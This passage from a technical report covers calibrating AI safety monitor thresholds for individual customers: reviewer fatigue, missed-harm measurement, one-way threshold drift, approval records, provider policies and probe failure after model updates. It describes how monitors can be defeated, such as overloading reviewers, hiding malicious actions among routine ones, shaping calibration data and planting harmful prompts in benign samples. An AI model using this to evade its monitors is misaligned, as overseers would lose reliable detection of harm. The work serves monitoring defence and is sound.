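However, a small customer also has few excess alarms. At 1,000 sessions a month, the new customer has 12 more false alarms than it would with the looser threshold. Reviewing them takes an hour at five minutes each, and the provider can do this itself without interrupting the customer. The provider can also combine evidence from similar small customers and loosen the threshold for all of them. Lowering the standard of evidence for anyone with little data would instead give an attacker a reason to open a new account.

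### Tired reviewers

A stricter threshold can also make a system less safe if the reviewers can't keep up. Turan simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When reliability began to fall after 50 reviews, the safest policy sent 72% of the 125 test actions for review and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when every action was sent for review.

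Applying Turan's model to the new customer shows when this matters. Suppose one reviewer handles only this customer and can review 50 alarms a day.

| Sessions a day | Alarms, default | Harm caught after review, default | Alarms, looser threshold | Harm caught after review, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 90% | 11 | 75% |
| 5,000 | 114 | 62% | 54 | 75% |

The looser threshold catches more harm above about 3,800 sessions a day. An attacker could also overload the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 routine ones got through 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of the routine actions for review.

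These results follow from the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan did not measure in people. Some evidence suggests that human review is fallible even without fatigue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for specific evidence.

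The objection is therefore valid for a provider that can show its reviewers are overloaded. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests two measurements: the share of alarms that nobody investigates, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. If either is high, both parts of the rule should count the harm caught after review, not the harm that raises an alarm. The provider should also consider its other customers, because reviewers usually share one queue. Hiring another reviewer, or loosening the threshold where alarms are least often real, may do more good.

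### Does caution belong only in the costs?

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that US regulators were distorting their decisions by building caution into their estimates of cancer risk. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. The exaggeration also differs between risks, so regulators may spend heavily on small dangers and neglect larger ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to give realistic estimates and policymakers to decide how much caution to apply. Sadatsafavi and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty about a medical model should determine whether to gather more evidence, not whether to adopt the model. Finkel opposed such arguments in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* and called for preserving both good science and prudence.

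The warning about multiplied caution applies to the new customer. The separate 95% bounds are about 0.21% for harmful traffic and 30 percentage points for the fall in recall. Multiplying them gives 0.61 added misses per 1,000 sessions, but both are unlikely to be that bad at once, so the 95% bound on the product is only 0.37. The provider should therefore apply the bound once, to the product, and record the best estimate of 0.13 beside it.

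The rest of the objection is stronger, because using the bound here has the same effect as multiplying the weight given to a miss by 2.8. A provider could use the best estimate with that higher weight and reach the same decision. Unlike a fixed multiplier, though, the bound adds less caution as evidence accumulates. The main reason for using the bound is that missed harm goes unnoticed, so a provider that regularly reviews a good sample of sessions below the threshold would need it less.

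### Alternatives to loosening

The provider can often reduce the burden of false alarms without giving up as much recall. The simplest option is to keep the default and review the extra alarms. At five minutes per alarm, the 12 extra false alarms take an hour to review per 1,000 sessions. The default also catches 0.15 more harmful sessions per 1,000, so the provider spends almost seven hours of review on each additional one, which may be worthwhile for a monitor against weapons development.

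It can also send this customer's alarms to a second monitor, such as a larger language model that is too expensive to run on all traffic. Suppose this model clears 70% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones.

| Option | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Harmful sessions missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 22 | 0.10 |
| Raise the threshold | 10 | 0.25 |
| Default plus second monitor | 7 | 0.15 |

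With these figures, the second monitor is better than a higher threshold on both counts. It is also better than keeping the default, unless one miss is worse than about 340 false alarms. But the figures are invented, and the second monitor's local recall is as uncertain as the first one's. The second monitor adds few misses if both models overlook the same attacks, but it could add many if it dismisses attacks that resemble the customer's ordinary work.

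A third option is to make each alarm less disruptive, for instance by letting the session continue while a reviewer looks at it. This works better for misuse that takes many steps than for a single request for dangerous information.

### What more data would be worth

More data has value only if it could change the decision. Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimate this value by simulation. They draw plausible true rates, generate the data a new study would produce, and measure how much the decisions improve on average. They applied this method to a model that predicts deaths after a heart attack, which they had tested on 500 US patients. With a 2% risk cutoff, testing the model on 1,000 more patients would be worth 806 additional correctly identified deaths a year across the country. Samples above 4,000 added little. With cutoffs of 5% and 10%, even perfect information was worth nothing, because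 it would not have changed the decision to use the model.

The same calculation for the new customer assumes that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, that recall would fall by 15 points, and that the harmful rate is one of the three values considered earlier. The probabilities already account for the 300 benign sessions.

| Harmful rate | Probability | Net gain from loosening, in false alarms per 1,000 sessions |
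|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 54% | +10.5 |
| 0.1% | 43% | +4.5 |
| 1% | 3% | −63 |

The average gain is 5.9, so on the best estimate the provider should loosen. Knowing the true rate would let it avoid the loss in the last row, which is worth 0.028 × 63, or about 1.8 false alarms per 1,000 sessions. Reviewing another 300 random sessions, and loosening unless at least two are harmful, would achieve about 1.35 of that. If reading a session takes as much work as handling a false alarm, the review takes as much work as handling 300 false alarms and is worthwhile only if the customer will have more than about 220,000 further sessions.

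*When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) offers a substitute, the A-value, for cases with no credible prior. The A-value is the highest price worth paying for a further study, judged by the worst case, and calculating it requires only an estimate and its standard error. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout, the median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean was $310,000, so more research was worth little for most programmes and a great deal for a few. The method leaves out the benefits lost while waiting for more evidence, and for this customer waiting means more weeks of false alarms.

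Learning about rare harm through random sampling takes many cases. Kaur calculates that, with a cost ratio of 100 and even starting odds, a test that finds no harm must include at least 915 cases to justify release if the harm rate of concern is 1%, and 9,204 if it is 0.1%.

For a higher threshold, the provider can look at something more specific: the alarms that would disappear. Loosening pays if fewer than about 1 in K of them is real, where K is the cost of a miss in false alarms. By the rule for samples without events, m false alarms in a row put the upper bound on the real share at 3/m, so the provider needs

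m ≥ 3K.

For a cost ratio of 50, the number needed is 150 consecutive false alarms with scores between the old and new thresholds. At 12 per 1,000 sessions, collecting them would take 12,500 sessions. Waiting that long has an expected loss equivalent to about 73 false alarms, compared with 300 for the random review, and the reviewers would be handling these alarms anyway. One real alarm among them raises the number needed to about 240. This is likely, because if 1 in 81 alarms is real, there is only a 16% chance that 150 in a row are all false. The alarms must also come from many separate users, and the count covers only attacks that people made while the old threshold was in place.

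## How sparse local data loosens a safety default unnoticed

A provider with little local data sees much more evidence for loosening its monitor than for tightening it. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions, and 2.2% of benign sessions raise an alarm. On average, 300 sessions contain about seven false alarms and 0.03 missed harmful sessions. If this imbalance leads the provider to loosen the monitor wrongly, no alarm or complaint will reveal the mistake, so the provider has to look for it.

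### A clean record mistaken for safety

The new customer's 300 harmless sessions are weak evidence that this customer is safer than most, though somebody at the provider may conclude that it is. A customer with the average harmful rate of 1 in 1,000 would show no harm in 300 sessions 74% of the time, and a customer ten times safer would do so 97% of the time. The sample therefore multiplies the odds that the customer is the safer kind by only 97/74, or 1.31. A provider that initially put the chance of the safer kind at 20% should now raise it to about 25%.

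In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, Dimick and Welch (2008) used US Medicare data on five high-risk operations to test whether hospitals with no deaths from 1997 to 1999 had lower death rates in 2000. For four of the operations, these hospitals' death rates were not significantly lower than other hospitals'. For the fifth, pancreatic cancer surgery, their death rate was higher, at 11.2% compared with 8.7%.

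Small numbers probably explain much of this. A hospital that performs three such operations, each with an 8.7% risk of death, has no deaths 76% of the time. Choosing hospitals with clean records therefore tends to favor those with few patients, even though the busier ones may be better because they have more practice. A provider that rewards customers for having no incidents will likewise tend to reward those it has observed least.

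The warning sign is a zero reported without its sample size. A provider can prevent the misreading by recording, beside every zero, how many events an average customer would have had in the same sample and the upper bound on the rate from the 3/n rule. For the new customer, the entry would be "0 harmful sessions found, 0.3 expected, rates up to 1% possible". A zero is weak evidence that a customer is safer than average unless the expected number is at least about three.

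### Reviewing only the alarms

Reviewers normally read the sessions that raise alarms, so the provider knows only about the harmful sessions that the monitor caught. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant it released commits another crime, but not whether one it jailed would have.

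The same problem occurs in medicine, where it is called verification bias, because patients with a normal test result seldom get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical cancer screening programme for 500 people.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
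| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling both groups up to include the people who had no biopsy gives an estimated 67 of 117 cancers caught, a recall of 57%. If doctors had biopsied only people with abnormal scans, the apparent recall would have been 100%. A provider that reviews only its safety monitor's alarms will also measure a recall of 100%, regardless of how many cases the monitor misses.

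The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

Checking alarms more carefully doesn't help find the cases a monitor misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Judged against the text of the advertisements, about 95% of its "remote" labels were right, so a researcher who read a sample of them would have been satisfied. The errors in the study's pay estimates came from the remote jobs the model had missed, and removing all its false positives hardly changed the result.

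The remedy is to review a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm, and the sample has to be large. Suppose reviewers have found 50 harmful sessions among the about 2,250 alarms from 100,000 of the new customer's sessions. They then read a random sample of the other 97,750. The table shows what the provider could conclude from finding no misses, and how likely the sample would be to include at least one if the monitor had missed another 50 harmful sessions.

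| Sessions without an alarm that reviewers read | 95% lower bound on recall if they find no harm | Chance of finding a miss if true recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 34% | 79% |
| 6,000 | 52% | 96% |
| 30,000 | 86% | almost 100% |

A sample of 300 would reliably expose only a monitor that misses nearly everything. The sample's recall estimates are also erratic. One miss in the sample would represent 326 in the full traffic and put estimated recall at 13%, while no misses would put it at 100%, so a sample this small can't produce the true figure of 50%.

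Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example. With 40 biopsies after a normal scan, the corrected recall is 77% if two find cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own work have a perverse incentive to use a small sample if they report only their best estimate of recall, because a small sample is less likely to contain a miss. Reporting the lower bound removes this incentive, since the bound rises only if reviewers read more.

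Lawyers face the same burden when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a lawsuit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calculates that measuring recall to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 relevant documents, which means reviewing about 38,500 random documents if 1% are relevant. The calculation assumes recall near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, measuring a safety monitor's recall that precisely would require reading about 385,000 sessions. Some vendors sample only 385 documents in total, relevant or not. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that such a sample may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

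### Making the sample go further

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading if they sample more heavily where misses are likely. They sort the sessions that raised no alarm into bands by score, read a random sample from each band, and scale each result up to the size of its band. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for estimating how much forbidden content a platform misses. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still make the final judgement. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found that sampling by band cut the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 in a test on reports of central bank interviews with firms.

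The gain is smaller if some attacks score very low. Suppose 40 of the customer's 50 misses are among the 5,000 highest-scoring sessions below the threshold, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 92,750. If reviewers read 3,000 sessions chosen at random from all 97,750, the estimated number of misses has a typical error of about 40. Reading 1,500 from each group instead reduces the error to about 27. Nearly all of that error comes from the ten low-scoring misses, so reviewers should never sample only the sessions just under the threshold.

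A second monitor can also search for cases the first one missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined this with random sampling in an audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot. A language model screened 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and clinicians reviewed the ones it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had not. They confirmed a risk in 80 conversations, and the chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of them.

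This search could find only conversations that the language model had flagged, so clinicians also judged 600 random ones without seeing its verdicts. Six contained a risk, and the model had flagged all six. Its recall in the sample was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% interval ran from 54% to 100%. Harm in the provider's example is a tenth as common, at 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a random sample of 600 sessions would contain no harmful session 55% of the time.

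Statistical correction alone can't replace labels from below the threshold. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels. Many of these adjustments give extra weight to labeled cases that were unlikely to be labeled. If reviewers read only alarms, no session below the threshold gets a label, so these adjustments have no cases from that range to reweight.

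Different thresholds can supply some of the missing labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that another official with a different rule might have labelled a case that the first left unlabelled, provided that cases reach officials more or less at random. A provider can arrange this by keeping the default threshold on a random tenth of a loosened customer's sessions. If loosening adds 0.15 misses per 1,000 sessions, as in the earlier example, the default threshold would catch one of these extra misses about every 67,000 sessions. The provider would therefore have to combine results from many customers, and it would still learn nothing about attacks that score below the default.

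### A better-looking threshold that catches less

Recalibrating on a small local sample can improve the figures that people watch while detection gets worse. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five types of neural network on each of three public datasets to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They tested every network on the other two datasets, then reset each threshold using 10% of the new dataset (between 48 and 70 images) and measured the results on the other 90%.

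| | Original threshold | Threshold reset on local images |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy eyes correctly passed (specificity) | 50.6% | 67.0% |
| Glaucoma cases caught (recall) | 72.6% | 60.9% |
| All images classified correctly | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Average of specificity and recall | 61.6% | 63.9% |

Three of the four figures improved, but missed cases rose from 27 to 39 in 100. In the most extreme pair of datasets, the original threshold had labelled most images as glaucoma. Resetting it raised specificity from 18.7% to 60.2% and cut recall from 91.7% to 60.6%.

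Recall fell mainly because of the rule Rahman and colleagues used to choose a threshold, not because their sample was small. When they used 30% of the images instead of 5%, recall rose only from 58.7% to 62.5%, still well below the original 72.6%. The rule maximised the sum of recall and specificity, so it gave a lost point of either the same weight. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the change in threshold is worthwhile only if a missed case is no worse than about 1.4 false alarms. More local data would not have corrected the low weight the rule gave to missed cases.

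The text-similarity guardrail in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* failed more severely. The calibration rule set the threshold just above the fourth-highest of 192 legitimate scores, which allows up to three alarms. The guardrail raised none, so the four highest scores must have been tied, perhaps because those replies were word-for-word copies of text the agent had read.

| | Default threshold | Calibrated threshold |
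|---|---|---|
| False alarms, calibration replies | – | 0 of 192 for each model |
| False alarms, new formats, Luna | 70 of 192 (36%) | 15 of 192 (8%) |
| False alarms, new formats, Sol | 98 of 192 (51%) | 69 of 192 (36%) |
| Successful attacks caught, Luna | 11 of 19 | 1 of 19 |

No attack succeeded against Sol, so the study provides no evidence of how calibration affected detection there. An earlier run of the experiment is more worrying for a provider because the calibrated threshold missed all 13 successful attacks. It gave no false alarms on the test replies, which used the same request templates as the calibration replies, so anyone who checked only false alarms would have judged the calibration perfect.

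Both studies suggest that a report of fewer false alarms or better accuracy is a warning sign if it doesn't also give recall. They also suggest testing each proposed threshold on the central collection of attacks before using it. This test can't measure local recall, but it would have exposed the problem with the guardrail immediately.

The acceptance test needs enough cases too. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a safety classifier with an added probe failed a test on 300 labelled items but passed on 2,820. The smaller test wrongly rejected the classifier, which is a cautious error, but small tests can also approve bad thresholds. If passing requires catching at least 18 of 20 attacks, a monitor with a true recall of 75% will pass about 9% of the time.

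### Lucky samples among many customers

If a provider has many customers, some will qualify for a looser monitor by chance. A provider might have 100 identical customers, each with a false-positive rate of exactly 1% and harm in 1 session in 1,000. None of them needs a different threshold. The provider reviews 300 random sessions from each customer, which contain three false alarms on average. It loosens the monitor for any customer whose sample has no harm and at least a set number of false alarms. The table gives the expected number of customers that qualify at least once, if every review uses new sessions.

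| Condition for loosening | One review | Four reviews | Twelve reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm found | 74 | over 99 | 100 |
| No harm, at least 6 false alarms | 6 | 22 | 53 |
| No harm, at least 9 false alarms | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |

With monthly reviews, more than half of these ordinary customers would meet the middle condition within a year, even though six alarms in 300 sessions is twice the average rate. If the provider then halved their alarms, recall for those customers would fall from 51% to 41% in the earlier bell-curve example.

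Repeated reviews are also likely to be biased toward approval, because customers can ask again next month if a request fails but have no reason to if it succeeds. Each approval may look sound on its own, because its file contains only the sample that finally met the condition.

Shrinkage limits this problem only if the provider has estimated the between-deployment variance well. If customers are identical, the correct variance is zero, and every combined estimate would stay at 1%. If the provider instead used the earlier figure of 0.7 percentage points, a customer with six alarms would have a combined estimate of 1.6%.

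A customer that qualified by chance will probably return to about 1% false alarms in its next sample, even if its threshold stays the same. The provider can therefore require a second, new sample to meet the same condition before changing any threshold. In the example, this reduces the number of customers that qualify in one round from six to about 0.4.

The provider should also count every review, including those that led to no change, and set a stricter condition for loosening when it plans more reviews. To keep the total chance of a mistaken loosening near 5% over 12 reviews, the chance at each review should be about 0.4%. Requiring nine or more false alarms in 300 before loosening is roughly that strict.

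### Changes that go only one way

Customers complain about false alarms but seldom about missed attacks, which they rarely notice. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were false, depending on the benchmark and monitor. The share is usually higher in live traffic, where harm is rarer. In the provider's original table of 100,000 sessions, 92% of alarms were false.

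Yan and colleagues built a system that sorts alarms so that reviewers see the probable false ones first. It leaves the monitor's decisions unchanged, and at a review budget of 5% it finds a third more false alarms than the best earlier method. But because the review queue contains only alarms, a provider that used the results to adjust thresholds would collect evidence for loosening them faster than before, without collecting any more evidence against it.

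When requests all go in one direction, random estimation errors move the threshold steadily that way. Suppose 2.33 is the right threshold for a customer, and each review of 300 new benign sessions estimates it with a typical error of 0.22, as in the bell-curve example. If the provider adopted every estimate, the errors would cancel out over time. The table shows the average result if the provider adopts only estimates above the current threshold.

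| Reviews | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 51% |
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.8% | 47% |
| 4 | 2.56 | 0.5% | 42% |
| 12 | 2.68 | 0.4% | 37% |

The customer's traffic never changed, and each estimate was unbiased. A provider can detect this drift by counting how many changes loosened the monitor and how many tightened it. The provider should also compare each new threshold with the original default, because if it compares only with the previous setting, each in a series of small losses can look acceptable. The asymmetric rule proposed earlier slows the drift but can't stop it if the provider measures each change from the previous setting.

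Staffing can also push a monitor toward looser settings. U.S. Bank used software that flagged transactions for possible money laundering. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, the bank capped the number of alerts so that it could employ fewer investigators. It had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

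From 2007, the bank's investigators checked for misses by reviewing samples of transactions that fell just below the alert limits. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a report of suspicious activity. At that rate, lowering the limits would have been worthwhile even if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. Some employees wanted to lower them, but the bank instead stopped the sampling in April 2012.

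A later review, mostly of six-month periods, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that had been missed because alerts were suppressed. The sampling had worked as a safeguard, but the people who would have had to hire more investigators could also stop it. An unexplained end to sampling below the threshold is therefore a warning sign.

### When loosened deployments feed the pool

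A loosened deployment can also distort the evidence the provider uses for other deployments. Suppose the provider estimates the share of harmful traffic by counting the flagged sessions that reviewers confirm as harmful. If the true share is 0.1% and the monitor's recall is 90%, the estimate is 0.09%. Loosening the monitor lowers the estimate to 0.075% at 75% recall and 0.05% at 50%, so harm appears to fall because the monitor catches less of it.

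That makes the next loosening look less harmful. Suppose a change removes 12 false alarms per 1,000 sessions but lowers recall by 15 percentage points. Given the true share of harm, the change is worthwhile only if one miss is less bad than 80 false alarms. Given the shares the provider sees, that threshold rises to 89, then 107, then 160. A provider that considers one miss as bad as 100 false alarms would correctly refuse the change at first and approve it later, even though the traffic had not changed.

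Retraining the monitor on reviewed alarms can do more damage. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on cases above its threshold can end up as far as possible from the one that complete data would produce. In their example, translated to monitoring, every case is harmful, but a tenth are of a kind that scores above the threshold and the rest are of a kind that scores below it. The model has one adjustable number, and increasing it raises the first kind's score and lowers the second's. With complete data, the best value is zero, which treats the two kinds alike. With labels for alarms only, retraining pushes the number to its maximum, and nine-tenths of the harmful cases get the lowest score the model can give.

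One remedy is to keep the unlabelled cases in the training data and assume the worst about them within a plausible range, instead of dropping them. In simulated lending decisions, this performed almost as well as having every label. But it requires a reasonable range for the probability of harm below the threshold, and finding that range still takes some labels from below the threshold.

Valdrighi and colleagues note that loan applicants can change the information a model receives to get the decision they want. A customer may likewise shape its own calibration data.

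The provider should store the score of every session, including those without an alarm, so that it can calculate how each deployment would have performed at the default threshold and pool those figures. If it pooled rates from different thresholds instead, a customer whose false-positive rate fell from 2.2% to 1% because of a looser threshold would look like one whose traffic naturally causes few false alarms, and the pooled rate for similar customers would be too low. The provider should estimate the share of harmful traffic only from random samples of all sessions, because the number of confirmed alarms depends on the threshold.

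## Approving, reviewing and withdrawing a local calibration

Before using a local calibration, a provider should write down the evidence for it, who approved it and when it expires. Without a record, a looser threshold can stay in use after the traffic and the model that justified it have changed, and nobody can check whether it still makes sense.

### The approval record

The table shows a possible record for the new customer. It covers the first of the two small steps considered earlier, which lowers the estimated false-positive rate from 2.2% to 1.6%.

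| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Raise the threshold from the point where the pooled false-positive rate is 1% to the point where it is 0.6% |
| Sample and sampling method | 300 sessions from 300 users, drawn at random from all sessions in one month; 9 false alarms at the default, 7 at the new threshold; 0 harmful sessions found, 0.3 expected |
| Alarm unit | The session, with one alarm if any step exceeds the threshold |
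| Pool | 40 deployments, average rate 1%, standard deviation 0.7 percentage points |
| Local weight | 0.6, from a prior sample size of 200 |
| Expected change in missed harm | 0.04 more misses per 1,000 sessions, 95% bound 0.12; central recall falls from 90% to 85%; local recall unknown |
| Cost ratio | One miss is as bad as 40 false alarms |
| Versions | Model, monitor and prompt format |
| Approver | A named member of the safety team |
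| Expiry | Three months after the sample, or the next change to the model or monitor if that comes sooner |
| Fallback | The global default in force on that day |

Someone else should be able to repeat the calculation from these entries.

The threshold is recorded as a pooled false-positive rate because a model update can change what a raw score means. For the same reason, the fallback is the current default rather than a stored number.

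The approver should not manage the customer's account or the budget for reviewers, so that a conflict of interest like U.S. Bank's cannot arise.

### What AI providers publish

As of late 2026, four major AI providers have published rules for customers who want different safeguards, and none uses the customer's measured false-positive rate. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* assess applications from security professionals. Microsoft's guidance and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* let customers choose many filter thresholds themselves.

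| Provider | Basis for a change | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Identity and trust checks, risk, intended use | Refusals of cybersecurity work, depending on the model and level of access | Usage policies and some other safeguards |
| Anthropic | Verified identity, description of the work, promised security controls | Blocking of cybersecurity work by safety classifiers | Usage policy |
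| Microsoft | Customer choice for thresholds; approval and account status for switching filters off | Severity thresholds, or whole filters | No fixed category named |
| Google | Customer choice | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, which customers can switch off | Built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |

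Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says Anthropic can adjust its blocks on work with clear defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities to test a system, but doesn't adjust its blocks on activities with little defensive use, such as writing ransomware.

OpenAI and Anthropic may well look at traffic internally, but these rules set no minimum sample, no limit on additional missed harm and no general expiry date for an approval. They also don't explain whether approval raises a threshold, switches off a classifier or changes the model's own behaviour.

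Identity checks provide a different kind of evidence from a traffic sample. They can lower the provider's estimate of the share of harmful sessions, but they don't measure false alarms or recall. If vetting reduced the harmful share from 0.1% to 0.02%, the full loosening considered earlier would break even at 400 false alarms per miss instead of 80. The provider would still need evidence that vetted customers are five times safer and that nobody else can use their accounts.

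Some settings can remove protection without the customer realising it. Microsoft lets customers assign a set of filters, called a guardrail, to an AI agent, and this guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in users' messages and final answers, nothing checks the agent's tool calls for violence. An approval record for such a change should list every check that the new setting drops.

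Google's *Safety settings* states that the adjustable filters in the Gemini API are off by default. Google offers two ways to stop a filter from blocking. One still returns a rating for each answer, while the other returns none, so the developer can't later work out what the filter would have caught.

### Site-specific changes to medical software

Regulators of medical devices have dealt more directly with changes at a single site. The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer request advance approval for planned changes to AI software. The request includes a plan that describes each change, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and assesses its benefits and risks.

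The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that a plan may cover changes for one site or patient as well as changes to every device, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA asks manufacturers to state which kind of change they intend to make.

In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA staff said that a manufacturer can skip a new review only if the approved plan lists the change and the result meets criteria set in advance. The manufacturer should then document the change. An approved plan applies only to the version of the device for which the FDA approved it, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to seek approval for the plan again.

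An AI provider with hundreds of customers could use a similar plan. It might let the provider loosen the threshold once, by a small amount, for any customer with at least 300 random sessions from separate users, if the change passes the cautious test and the new threshold still catches 85% of central attacks. For each customer, the provider would then only need to record the change and check it against the plan. The main difference is that the FDA reviews manufacturers' plans from outside, while an AI provider would approve its own.

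Ballard Spahr notes that manufacturers must assess the risks of their changes together as well as one by one. This matters for monitors because each loosening can look negligible on its own. If 100 customers, each with 10,000 sessions a month, had the same loosening as the new customer, 0.04 additional misses per 1,000 sessions would add up to about 40 a month.

### Why a model update ends the calibration

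A probe scores the internal activations of the model it monitors, so updating the model can change every score even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 of these tests on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

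The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by at most 0.0058. The table shows four of the tests.

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 17 times | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 times | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
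| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | 1.06 times | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, a failure customers would notice within hours. (The ratio of these figures is 15, but the table gives 17 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the data.) In the last row, the probe missed more than twice as much harm, but nobody would complain because false alarms almost disappeared.

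The results probably overstate how often a routine update causes problems. Eight of the ten increases came from a first batch of tests, most of which compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version and left out the usual chat formatting. In the second batch, which mostly compared versions or training stages of instruction-tuned models, the rate at least doubled or halved in three of nine tests. Only one test showed a large fall in recall, too few to estimate how common such falls are.

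Smaller updates can also raise the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on safety data for just 25 steps, the rate reached 21 times its target at the worst-affected layer. When they trained on general instructions instead, the highest rate at any layer was 1.6 times the target.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim tried a rule based on AUROC, which measures ranking, at many layers of the models. It detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Rescoring stored benign prompts and counting those above the threshold detected 93.6% of these cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others.

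A similar check uses only the average and standard deviation of the benign scores. If these move from μ₀ and σ₀ to μ₁ and σ₁, and the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate at threshold T changes by a factor of about

Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Q(z) is the area of the standard bell curve above z. Suppose T is 2.33, and an update moves the average from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. The false-positive rate then rises from 1% to about 3.3%. This check detected 91.8% of the large changes and correctly cleared 89.8% of the other cases. It may suit a small customer better than counting, because 300 sessions contain only about three alarms at a 1% rate, while all 300 contribute to the average.

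Shire and Kim then reset the threshold using 1,000 benign prompts scored by the updated model. Across the nine tests in the first batch, the average false-positive rate was then between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Recall did not always return to its earlier level. After the Mistral-7B update, the probe with the reset threshold caught 62.6% of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 71.3% before.

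To reset a local threshold this way, the provider needs the customer's sessions, because the new model can't compute its scores from the old ones. If the customer's contract forbids storing sessions, the provider can't update the local threshold and should switch to the new default. Prompts from other customers are not a safe substitute, because a threshold set on one population can miss its target on another.

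The stored sessions also have to be benign. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 benign prompts with very high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. Reviewers should therefore check the sessions themselves instead of relying on the customer's description of them as benign.

### Cisco's fixed score scale

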